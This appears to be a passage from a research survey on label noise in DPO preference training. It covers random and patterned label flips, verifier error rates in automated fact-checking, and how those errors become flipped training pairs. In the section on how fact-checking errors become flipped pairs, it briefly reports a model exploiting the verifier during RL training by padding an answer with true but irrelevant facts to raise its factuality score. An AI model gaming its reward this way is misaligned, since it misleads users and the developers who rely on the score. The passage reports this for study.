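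Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. RW-DPO first divides the margins by a measure of their spread, so that the same cutoff works as the margins grow. Any pair that the model ranks as labelled, or contradicts only mildly, keeps a weight of exactly 1. Beyond the cutoff, the weight falls as the contradiction grows. A penalty discourages low weights but stops growing at a certain point, so under some settings the method can reverse a strongly contradicted label. At a margin of −3, lowering w from 1 to 0.75 is enough to cut the pair's pull from 0.95 to 0.08.

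The simulations used 2,000 or 8,000 pairs with 10 or 50 numerical features each. The true reward gap was a weighted sum of the features, and each method estimated the weights. Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how well the estimated weights rank answers, and the relative error, which also includes errors in overall scale.

Random flips mostly distorted the scale. DPO's relative error rose from 0.16 without flips to 0.87 with 40% of labels flipped. Its angle averaged about 22 degrees over flip rates of 10 to 40%, compared with 9 degrees on correct labels. The noise-resistant methods had hardly better angles, and their advantage was almost entirely in estimating the scale.

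In a second design, the flips clustered on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to quality. When the features had a symmetric distribution, these flips raised the angle no more than random flips did, because they favored high and low values of the irrelevant feature about equally often. With skewed features, the flips no longer favored both equally, and DPO's angle rose from 16 degrees at 10% flips to 24, 37 and then 58 degrees at 40%, an average of 34 degrees. No method recovered the right direction at 40%.

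In a third design, Luo and colleagues flipped 5 or 10% of all labels, but only on pairs with a gap above a threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, DPO's angle was 8.6 degrees, against 4.5 degrees for a fit to the correct labels and 5.3 degrees for RW-DPO. As the threshold rose from 1.5 to 4.5, the share of flips that RW-DPO flagged rose from 70% to 98%, and its angle fell from 6.4 to 5.0 degrees. Clearer flips therefore did less harm to RW-DPO, which can detect flips. Luo and colleagues give plain DPO's error only for the threshold of 3.5, so it is unknown whether clearer flips also do it less harm. They ran no simulation with flips confined to close pairs, so their conclusion about those pairs is supported only by their mathematics.

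### Random flips in a language model

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with a beta of 0.01. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and repeated every run with three seeds. A reward model compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO for two passes on the unflipped labels:

| Measure | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
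| DPO win rate, one pass | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| DPO win rate, two passes | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| RW-DPO win rate, two passes | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO win rate, two passes | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| DPO preference accuracy, two passes | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |

After two passes, DPO's win rate fell by about 4 points for each of the first two 10-point increases in noise, and by 7 points for the third. The decline steepens as it did for Gao and colleagues, though it is visible from the start. Preference accuracy changed by less than 2 points, so measuring it alone would have missed most of the damage. The second pass improved DPO at every flip rate, whereas in *ROPO*'s tests on TL;DR, extra passes over flipped data made the model worse.

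RW-DPO's win rate did not fall, even though the method missed most of the flips. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, three quarters of the pairs whose weight it reduced had not been flipped, although some of their labels may have been wrong in the original data. The settings did not allow it to reverse a label; the lowest possible weight was 0.54.

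PLC-DPO did equally well with a less targeted correction. When Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights from the final model, flipped and unflipped pairs received the same average correction. PLC-DPO's own paper reported much better targeting, possibly because it measured the weights differently. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of their benefit in this test therefore probably came from limiting the influence of contradicted labels in general, and less from identifying the flipped ones.

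### Flips that follow answer length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random flips with flips chosen by answer length, at the same rates. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and chose the length-dependent flips so that the labels favored shorter answers. The table gives preference accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Method | Flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
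| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

At a flip rate of 10%, random flips lowered DPO's accuracy by 1 point, while length-dependent flips lowered it by nearly 12, to barely better than guessing. DPO did slightly better at 20% and 30% than at 10%, so individual figures may be off by a few points. The gap between the two kinds of flip at 10% and 20% is much larger than that.

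An example shows why. Suppose the chosen answer is the shorter one in exactly half of 10,000 pairs. Flipping 1,000 labels at random turns about 500 towards the shorter answer and about 500 towards the longer one, give or take 16 or so, so length still doesn't predict the label. If all 1,000 flipped labels had favored the longer answer, 60% of the labels would now favor the shorter one. A model could then fit the data almost as well by preferring short answers as by learning what the raters wanted, since DPO reached only 63% accuracy on held-out pairs even without added flips. At a flip rate of 20%, preferring the shorter answer would match 70% of the labels.

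More data would help with random flips but not with length-dependent ones. In a dataset a hundred times as large, the chance imbalance among random flips would be a tenth as large relative to the number of pairs, but length-dependent flips would still favor the shorter answer in 60% of pairs. Luo and colleagues similarly say that in their linear model, random flips shorten the vector of learned weights without changing its direction, while flips that depend on the features can change that direction.

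Dr. DPO, which had beaten DPO at every rate of random flips, fell below it when flips depended on length and their rate was 20% or higher. At 40% its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing. Its loss gives more influence to labels that match the model's existing preferences. Once a model has learned to prefer short answers, the flipped labels match that preference and gain influence, while correct labels favoring long answers lose influence. This would explain the drop in accuracy, although Cho, Kim and Kim did not test this mechanism directly.

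Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO) nudges the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average margin in a batch most quickly, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop the most. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the weights separated flipped from unflipped pairs only weakly. After one pass over the data, 30% of the pairs in the lowest fifth by weight were flips, compared with 17% in the highest fifth.

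GAPO was more accurate than DPO under length-dependent flips at rates of 10 to 30%, but the weighting may not be the reason. GAPO also divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which alone could weaken a preference for short answers. SimPO, an existing method, does the same, but the length test did not include it.

A second test, with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, did include SimPO but used only random flips. GAPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.6 points above SimPO's with the original labels and 2.7 points above it with 20% of labels flipped, so the noise did not widen GAPO's lead.

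### Flips set by features of the pair

Xu and colleagues flip labels with a simulator that computes a flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the model and the DPO margin. It uses averages and absolute differences, so the flip probability depends on how much the answers differ in length but not on which is longer. The simulator flips the label if this probability exceeds 0.8. The researchers adjust it until it has flipped the chosen share of labels.

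The threshold makes this noise severe. Within the kind of pair that the simulator selects, it flips every label, and elsewhere it flips none. The overall noise rate may be only 10%, but DPO learns the right order only where fewer than half the labels are wrong. It should therefore learn the reversed order on the selected kind and the right order on the rest. If that happens completely, and held-out pairs contain the same share of the selected kind, accuracy should be

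(1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a)

where e is the flip rate and a is the accuracy without flips. This simple prediction comes close to what Xu and colleagues measured for DPO with Pythia-1B:

| Flips | UltraFeedback, measured | UltraFeedback, predicted | Golden HH, measured | Golden HH, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | – | 98.9 | – |
| 10% | 61.8 | 64.6 | 93.5 | 89.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 83.5 | 79.3 |
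| 30% | 55.4 | 57.3 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 59.8 |

The UltraFeedback comparison is slightly uneven, because Xu and colleagues removed pairs with a score gap of 0.5 or less before adding flips but kept those pairs in the 0% run. On Golden HH, accuracy fell by about ten points for each ten-point increase in the flip rate from 10% to 30%. The chosen and rejected answers in that dataset differ so obviously that one would expect accuracy to stay near 99% up to a much higher rate of random flips.

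Win rates against the starting model showed a different pattern. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate did not decline steadily. It was 67.0% without flips, 56.4% with 20% flips and 64.4% with 40% flips. On Golden HH, it had already fallen to 34% with 10% flips, although the model still ranked 93.5% of held-out pairs correctly. Xu and colleagues link this steep fall to the clearly different distributions of chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. A model that learns to favor the rejected style on some kinds of pairs may use that style in many of its own answers.

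Raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% also lowered DPO's win rate for the larger models on UltraFeedback, from 62.9% to 56.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B.

Xu and colleagues propose flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates each pair's flip probability during training and corrects the loss accordingly. With 40% flips, its accuracy stayed at 70.8% on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on Golden HH. The test suited FA-DPO because the method models flips with the same type of formula that had produced them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but length had helped determine the flips. Real errors may depend on qualities that no one has thought to include, such as whether an otherwise good answer contains a false claim.

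### Wrong labels for the strength of a preference

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* tests noise in another kind of label. Its method, DPO-PoP, trains on two preference pairs at a time, with a label that records which preference is stronger. The loss uses the model's margin on the weaker pair as the minimum for the stronger pair. A wrong label swaps the roles of the two pairs, which trains the model toward the wrong margin. It does not teach the model the wrong order, because the better answer in each pair is still labeled correctly.

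The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback. The method's win rate against ordinary DPO declined under uniform label flips of 10, 30 and 50%. Under margin-dependent flips, which mostly affect preferences of similar strength, it hardly changed as the temperature increased from 1 to 16. It rose from 56% to 59% when the two pairs in each example were drawn at random. The paper concludes that the method is robust to this more realistic noise.

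The two results are hard to compare because the paper does not report the flip rate at each temperature. If the strengths are differences between UltraFeedback's scores, which go up to 10, a temperature of 16 makes the labels almost random. A pair whose scores differ by 2 points would get the wrong label 47% of the time, and even a pair with the widest possible difference would get it more than a third of the time. Labels this noisy should do roughly as much harm as 50% uniform flips did.

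Part of that harm may already be present at a temperature of 1. In the paper's main experiment, without added noise, the same version of DPO-PoP won 62.4% of comparisons, about 6 points more than at a temperature of 1. So similar win rates at temperatures from 1 to 16 don't show that margin-dependent flips are harmless.

### Which flips have been compared at equal rates

Three of these comparisons hold the noise rate fixed while changing which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in win rate between random flips and flips concentrated on close pairs. Cho, Kim and Kim found a large difference in preference accuracy between random and length-dependent flips, but did not report win rates for the length test. In the simulations of Luo and colleagues, feature-dependent flips turned the learned preferences further from the truth than random flips did, but the distribution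 of features also differed between the two designs. Xu and colleagues ran no random flips at matching rates, so their results do not show how much of DPO's decline came from the pattern of flips rather than their number.

Yu compared independent flips with flips near ties, also at one fixed rate, and found that the independent flips did far more harm. This fits the expectation that errors on clear pairs are worse, but Yu studied a form of reinforcement learning, not DPO.

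None of these studies compares a language model trained with DPO on clear-cut flips alone with one trained on the same number of close-call flips. This would be simple to test on pairs scored by a gold reward model. One run could flip labels only in the quarter of pairs with the widest score gaps, and another only in the quarter with the narrowest. Flipping 40% of the labels in that quarter would give an overall noise rate of 10% and still leave most of the quarter's labels correct. The two models' win rates would show which kind of error harms plain DPO more.

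## How fact-checking errors become flipped pairs

To train a model to make fewer false statements, developers need pairs in which one answer is more accurate than the other. Checking long answers by hand is slow, so they usually label the pairs with a verifier, a model or pipeline that classifies claims as correct or incorrect. The verifier's mistakes on single claims add up to an error in each answer's score. If these errors reverse the order of two answers' scores, the pair's label is flipped.

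### From claims to preference pairs

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built such pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 synthetic questions that call for factual knowledge. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, split every answer into verifiable claims, searched the web for evidence on each one and used a language model to classify whether the evidence supported it. An answer's measured factual precision is the share of its claims that VeriScore marks as supported, so an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75.

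Ten answers form 45 possible pairs. Among the pairs whose gap in measured precision exceeded a pair threshold of 0.1 and whose chosen answer was within 10% of the rejected answer's length, Chen and colleagues took the one with the widest gap. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without the length condition DPO would learn to write short answers. The researchers dropped questions with no qualifying pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

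DPO on these pairs raised average measured precision on six benchmarks from 55.9% to 67.8%. But GPT-4o judged the resulting answers better than the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons, down from 51.0% before DPO. VeriScore both labelled the pairs and measured the precision, and nobody checked either step by hand, because human verification costs about $4 per answer.

### How often verifiers are wrong

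False support means that the verifier accepts an unsupported claim, and false rejection means that it rejects a supported one. Each rate is a share of the claims on which that mistake is possible, so a false support rate of 15% means that the verifier accepts 15% of the unsupported claims.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared VeriScore with human judgment. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the 203 claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These shares imply a false support rate of about 7% and a false rejection rate of about 19%.

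The implied rates depend on the share of claims VeriScore accepts, which was about 60% for the 203 audited claims but only about 43% for the claims in the base model's biographies. If people confirmed its verdicts equally often on the biographies, false support would be about 3% and false rejection about 32%. The audit also undercounts the true claims VeriScore wrongly rejects, because the two annotators judged only whether the retrieved evidence supported a claim, and VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved evidence the same label as a false one.

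Other tests found far more false support. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026) ran several verifiers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, and found that VeriScore accepted half of the unsupported claims. They ran it with GPT-4.1 and scored only claims that closely matched the wording of a labelled one, which may explain part of the difference from the audit. The rates were mostly higher on their second test set, but that set comes from *VeriFastScore* (2025), which uses VeriScore's output as its reference. Those rates therefore largely measure disagreement between automatic systems.

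In *JuryProbe* (2026), panels of language models judging scientific claims without references accepted 21% of the false ones. Checking every accepted claim against evidence cut this to 1.6%. *FactReview* (2026) reports 6.8% false support for its own system for checking research papers and 15.3% for Codex, a general-purpose agent. A more lenient setting let the *FactReview* system reach a verdict on more claims but raised its false support to 10.4%.

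In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) looked at mistakes in the other direction. They gave ten language models the same evidence on 215 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted. The models answered "not enough information" on 8 to 38% of these claims. Some of these answers may have been correct, because nobody checked whether the evidence in this test was complete.

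| Verifier | False support | False rejection or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, audit by Amatya and colleagues | 7% (calculated) | 19% (calculated) |
| VeriScore with GPT-4.1, Zheng and colleagues | 50% | – |
| VeriFastScore, Zheng and colleagues | 36% | – |
| EAVer with an 8-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues | 36% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search, Zheng and colleagues | 42% | – |
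| GPT-4.1 without search, Zheng and colleagues | 61% | – |
| Panel without references, *JuryProbe* | 21% | – |
| Panel with evidence check, *JuryProbe* | 1.6% | – |
| Ten models, Pavlíček and colleagues | – | 8–38% |

Some studies instead report the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which is usually lower than the false support rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) estimates from a blind expert review that 3.2% of the claims its verifier accepted were wrong. If 10% of all the claims had been false and the verifier had accepted 90% of the true ones, that 3.2% would correspond to a false support rate of about 27%.

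A verifier can also judge single claims poorly and still help produce a usable training set. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, checked summaries of hospital stays against patient records. Their verifier's high-confidence flags for contradicted claims were right only 29% of the time and caught only 18% of such claims. They therefore combined the flags with other conditions. The rejected summary needed at least one flag, the chosen summary could have no more than one, and the two had to differ clearly in overall score while making a similar number of claims.

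### Flip rates when errors are independent

How many pairs a given verifier flips follows from its error rates, as long as it makes each mistake independently of the others. Write f for the false support rate and r for the false rejection rate. The expected measured precision of an answer is

measured precision = true precision × (1 − r) + (1 − true precision) × f

and subtracting two such scores gives

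measured gap = true gap × (1 − f − r)

If f and r are equal, the factor is 1 − 2e, the same as for random flips of preference labels.

Suppose two answers make 20 claims each, with true precisions of 0.80 and 0.70, and the verifier wrongly supports 15% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. The first answer has 16 true claims and 4 false ones, so the verifier accepts 16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.15 = 15 claims on average. The second has 14 true claims and 6 false ones, so it accepts 14 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.15 = 13.5. The expected gap is 1.5 claims, which is a precision difference of 0.075 instead of the true 0.10.

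Each verdict has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on a true claim and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 on a false one. Over all 40 claims, the variances sum to 3.975, which gives a standard deviation of about 2 claims, or 0.10 in precision. The measured gap has the wrong sign when it falls more than 0.075/0.0997 = 0.75 standard deviations below its expected value, which happens in about 23% of cases under a normal approximation. With true precisions of 0.80 and 0.50, the expected measured gap is 0.225, or 2.2 standard deviations, and about 1% of pairs flip.

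A pair threshold of 0.1 removes many of the flips on the closer pair, but it also removes most pairs of that kind. The measured gap exceeds 0.1 in the right direction 40% of the time and in the wrong direction 4% of the time, so the threshold keeps about 44% of these pairs, and about 9% of those it keeps are flipped. For the wider pair, it keeps 89%, with almost no flips.

The normal curve is only approximate here, because with 20 claims precision can change only in steps of 0.05. In an exact count, 15% of pairs are flipped and another 15% tie in measured precision. Counting half the ties as flips brings the rate back to 23%. The effect of the threshold also depends on whether a gap of exactly 0.1 is enough. If it is, 57% of the closer pairs remain and 11% of those are flipped. If the gap must exceed 0.1, as in the rule of Chen and colleagues, 33% remain and 7% of those are flipped.

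The next table repeats the normal approximation with error rates closer to the measured ones. The 10% false rejection rate in the last two rows is an assumption, because Zheng and colleagues report only false support.

| False support | False rejection | Flips, 0.80 against 0.70 | After a threshold of 0.1 | Flips, 0.80 against 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| 7% | 19% | 26% | 14% | 2% |
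| 36% | 10% | 31% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 27% | 16% |

Longer answers reduce flips because independent errors partly cancel. With 40 claims per answer and the error rates in the first row, the flip rate on the closer pair falls from 23% to 14%. Applying the threshold lowers it to 2%.

Independent errors like these resemble the Gaussian noise in the controlled study by Gao and colleagues, which added a separate random error to each answer's score. Most of the flips occur in pairs with small true gaps. If half the pairs in a dataset had true gaps of 0.10 and half had gaps of 0.30, the first row's verifier would flip 12% of all pairs. After the threshold is applied, 3% of the remaining pairs would be flipped, and nearly all of those would have true gaps of 0.10.

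Part of a verifier's error behaves like independent noise. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one fact-checker twice on 293 claims with the same evidence, and 20 verdicts changed. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore extracted the same list of claims from fewer than half of the answers. Averaging several runs would reduce this kind of error.

### Errors that follow a topic or a style

Averaging doesn't help when the evidence is missing. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, and the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Measured precision fell by about 20 points, and two trained models that had scored below the untrained model now scored above it. Changing the evidence source can also reverse the ranking of two answers, which flips the preference pair.

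Suppose the first answer in a pair has a true precision of 0.80 but covers an obscure part of the topic, where the search misses evidence for 60% of the true claims. The second has a true precision of 0.50 and covers a well-documented part, where the verifier wrongly rejects only 10% of the true claims. If the verifier also wrongly accepts 15% of the false claims in both answers, their expected measured precisions are 0.35 and 0.525. By the same approximation as before, the label is wrong 91% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, 98% of the pairs that pass are flipped. Longer answers don't help either, because the measured gap settles at −0.175, which still favors the second answer.

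If the search fails equally on both answers, the effect is milder. With a 60% false rejection rate on each, the gap between 0.80 and 0.70 shrinks from 0.10 to 0.025, and 43% of the labels are wrong, so they carry little information. The order reverses systematically only if the false support and false rejection rates add up to more than one. That could happen on a topic where most web pages repeat a misconception and few contain the correction.

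Measured retrieval failures are large enough to make such cases plausible. The accuracy of Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search full document collections instead of receiving only the evidence that human annotators had selected. Of 99 real-world claims, only 39 had every page cited by the annotators in the full collections, and the search delivered all of those pages to the judge for only six. On Wikipedia claims labeled undecidable by the benchmark, the fact-checker found pages about the right subject and usually reached a verdict anyway. It correctly abstained on 14 of 65 such claims, down from 49 with the selected evidence.

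Using several verifiers doesn't solve the problem if they fail on the same claims. In the test with ten models, at least seven abstained on 26 of the 215 claims. If the models had abstained independently at their measured rates, the expected number of such claims would be less than one. The clustering could come from insufficient evidence, shared habits of judgment or the benchmark labels. Whatever the cause, a majority vote would keep most of these verdicts.

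Wording can also affect verdicts. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), verifiers accepted the same false answers in all 90 trials when a tool's output was misleadingly worded and in none when it was clear. In a case from Pavlíček and colleagues, the wording of the claim itself caused the error. Their system ran an extra check on claims with words like "said" or "declared" to establish who had said what, and it mistook "states" for a verb of speech in a claim about revenue that "goes to states". Across the 293 claims, this check overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. A verifier with such a rule would mark down answers that name their sources, and the resulting flips would teach the model to stop naming them.

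A writer can also raise an answer's measured precision when the verifier makes no mistakes. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore counts repeated claims separately. An answer with 14 true claims and 6 false ones has a precision of 0.70, but restating ten of the true claims in other words raises it to 0.80. VeriScore also credits true claims that have nothing to do with the question. A model that lacked information about the garden designer Diego Suarez described what garden designers do in general and received a factuality score of 0.93. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions.

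A pair that favors an accurate but irrelevant answer can be labelled correctly for precision and still be flipped for overall quality. Chen and colleagues saw their model exploit this in early versions of their reinforcement learning. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their length condition for DPO pairs would not catch this, because an irrelevant answer can be as long as a relevant one. More data would only make such a pattern easier to learn, as with the length-dependent flips in the previous section.

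### Why the widest gap attracts verifier errors

The answer with the highest measured precision out of ten may be the most accurate, or it may be the one that verifier errors favored most. Choosing the pair with the widest gap therefore selects for both real differences in accuracy and verifier errors. Suppose all ten answers have 20 claims and a true precision of 0.75, so that every pair is a tie. If the verifier accepts 15% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, each measured precision has a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest and lowest of ten normal draws are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, which is 0.22 here. The selected pair's measured gap would average more than twice the required threshold, although the two answers are equally accurate.

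Nearly every question would pass a threshold of 0.1 under these conditions. Chen and colleagues kept about 3,700 of their roughly 4,000 questions. Their paired answers probably did differ in true precision, but the high share kept is weak evidence of this, because the threshold would have removed few questions either way. Passing a fixed threshold is even weaker evidence when more answers are sampled. *Mask-DPO* (2025) pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of 32 answers, scored by the share of their sentences that are free of hallucinations. Among 32 equally accurate answers with the same errors as above, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be 0.29.

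When the answers differ in true precision and the verifier's errors are independent, choosing the pair with the widest measured gap still avoids most flips. If the true precisions of the ten answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 24% of random pairs would be flipped, but only about 2% of the widest-gap pairs. The measured gap in those pairs would average 0.32, and nearly half of it would be verifier error. A developer who took it as the true difference in quality would overestimate that difference, but would rarely be wrong about which answer is better.

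Patterned errors spoil this advantage. Suppose the search fails badly on 2% of answers, whatever their quality. The chance of including at least one such answer is 4% in a random pair, 18% in ten samples, 48% in 32, and 98% in 200. If the failure lowers the score enough, the widest-gap rule selects the affected answer as the rejected one. A rare failure thus becomes common in the training data, and many of the resulting labels will be arbitrary or wrong.

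No experiment has measured this effect for factuality pairs, but there is related evidence from general reward models. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers while raising the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 did not improve consistently, and fell for some models. Choosing a rejected answer about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than choosing the lowest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the best such pairs reached a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the usual method.

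Scoring errors may not explain why the lowest-scoring answer was a poor choice for the rejected side, because errors should affect both ends of the ranking and the highest-scoring answer remained a good choice for the chosen side. The lowest answers may be so bad that the model learns little from rejecting them. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because pairs with these answers produced the lowest training loss. Pairs with small score gaps did much worse, though. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected answer from only five random samples and the chosen one from all the samples.

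*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the usefulness of wide reward gaps depends on a good reward model. It compared training on prompts with the widest reward gaps to training on prompts where the reward model's preferences between sampled answers varied most. The second set gave better results, and the advantage was larger with a less reliable reward model of 1 billion parameters.

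The gap in flagged claims can also be wide because one answer contains fewer claims overall. When Liu and colleagues removed their controls on repetition and the number of claims, the average difference in flagged claims between rejected and chosen summaries grew from 4.3 to 4.8, partly because the chosen summaries now contained 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. With the controls, the numbers of claims had been almost equal.

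## Experiments that train on imperfect factuality labels

The previous section calculated flip rates, but not how much a verifier's mistakes harm the trained model. Four experiments from 2026 used DPO to train models on pairs ordered by an imperfect judgment of factuality or correctness. One swapped the answers in pairs that favored the less factual one, one dealt with rejected answers that were true, and two built their pairs from the scores of unreliable verifiers.

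### Swapping pairs that favor the less factual answer

General preference data can reward false answers because raters weigh style and detail as well as truth. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs where this had happened in Skywork Reward-Preference, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, mark each answer as factual or hallucinated, and reversed the preference where the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual. To get more pairs that differed in factuality, they also had a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers.

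Their final dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, in 15,000 both are factual, and in 10,000 both are hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many pairs they swapped. The share can't exceed 44%, since every swapped pair ends up among the 20,000. The actual share is lower, because those 20,000 also include the pairs that were already in the right order and many of the artificial ones.

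Some swaps may also have created flips, because the labelling prompt required GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. A brief but true answer could therefore be rejected in favour of a more detailed one.

The method, F-DPO, also changes the loss. When the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, it subtracts beta × 100 from the margin. At a beta of 0.1 this is 10, which raises the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to almost 1. The weight then stays high until the margin approaches 10, whereas under plain DPO it fades much earlier.

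Chaduvula and colleagues tested the swap and the added margin separately on five models. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

| Model | Before DPO | Plain DPO | Swap only | Added margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
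| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Plain DPO made four of the five models less factual. Swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate by 2 to 6 points compared with plain DPO, bringing those four models back to about their starting level or below it. Adding the margin alone helped more than swapping alone on every model except Gemma. One of the margin-only results may be a copying error, because the paper gives identical figures for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B on all three measures.

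The added margin may also work partly by reducing the influence of flipped pairs, whose chosen answer is the hallucinated one. When such a pair is left unswapped, the formula adds 10 to the margin instead of subtracting it, and the pair's weight drops to about 0.00005. If the researchers applied the formula unchanged, the margin-only version practically discarded these pairs. The full method's gain of 2 to 8 points over that version would then be the benefit of swapping flipped pairs rather than discarding them.

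Yeh and Li mostly found the opposite on general preference data, where removing suspicious pairs beat relabelling them. The evaluation could explain some of the difference, since GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. Swapping labels trains a model to match GPT-4o-mini's factuality judgments, including its mistakes. On a sample of answers, though, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings.

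TruthfulQA provides evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-14B picked the true answer to 50.0% of its multiple-choice questions before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. These results support the full method but don't isolate the effect of swapping. On AlpacaEval prompts, hallucination rates after F-DPO stayed within 2 points of the starting models' rates, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

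The 10,000 pairs with two hallucinated answers are ties on factuality, and F-DPO trains on them as plain DPO would. Chaduvula and colleagues argue for keeping them because Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4% without them. The other results are less clear, because without these pairs the hallucination rate rose on three of the five models and fell on two, while the average factuality score rose on four.

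### When the rejected answer is also true

A defensible preference label can still train the wrong behavior. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara trained language models on texts and then used DPO to help them recall the facts. They took a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This works if the model's answer is wrong, but the models had already learned much of the material, so some rejected answers could be correct.

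The language model GPT-5 mini judged about two thirds of the 52,582 rejected answers for QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, to be factually right. It judged 85.2% of the 387,287 rejected answers for AToKE to be right. AToKE covers facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club in a given year.

Such pairs are ties on facts, but their labels always favor the reference answer and its style. Random labels on ties would cancel out, as in the tie training that Moya and colleagues studied. On QuALITY, the reference answer was the shorter one in at least 98% of pairs. Suppose the style difference is the same in 100 pairs and the rejected answer is wrong in only 15 of them. In the first training step, all 100 pairs push the model towards the reference style, but only 15 push it towards the facts. DPO also lowers the probability of the 85 rejected answers that are true.

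On AToKE, plain DPO lowered the accuracy of all three models that Yamamoto and Kawahara tested:

| Model | Rejected answers judged true | Accuracy before DPO | After plain DPO | After SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Gemma, whose rejected answers were most often wrong, lost the least accuracy. But the share of rejected answers that were true can't fully explain the losses, because it was nearly the same for Qwen3 and Llama, and Qwen3 lost more than twice as much accuracy as Llama. Gemma's share is also surprisingly low for a model that answered 68% of the test questions correctly. GPT-5 mini may have judged Gemma's training answers, which were longer than the other models' answers, more strictly.

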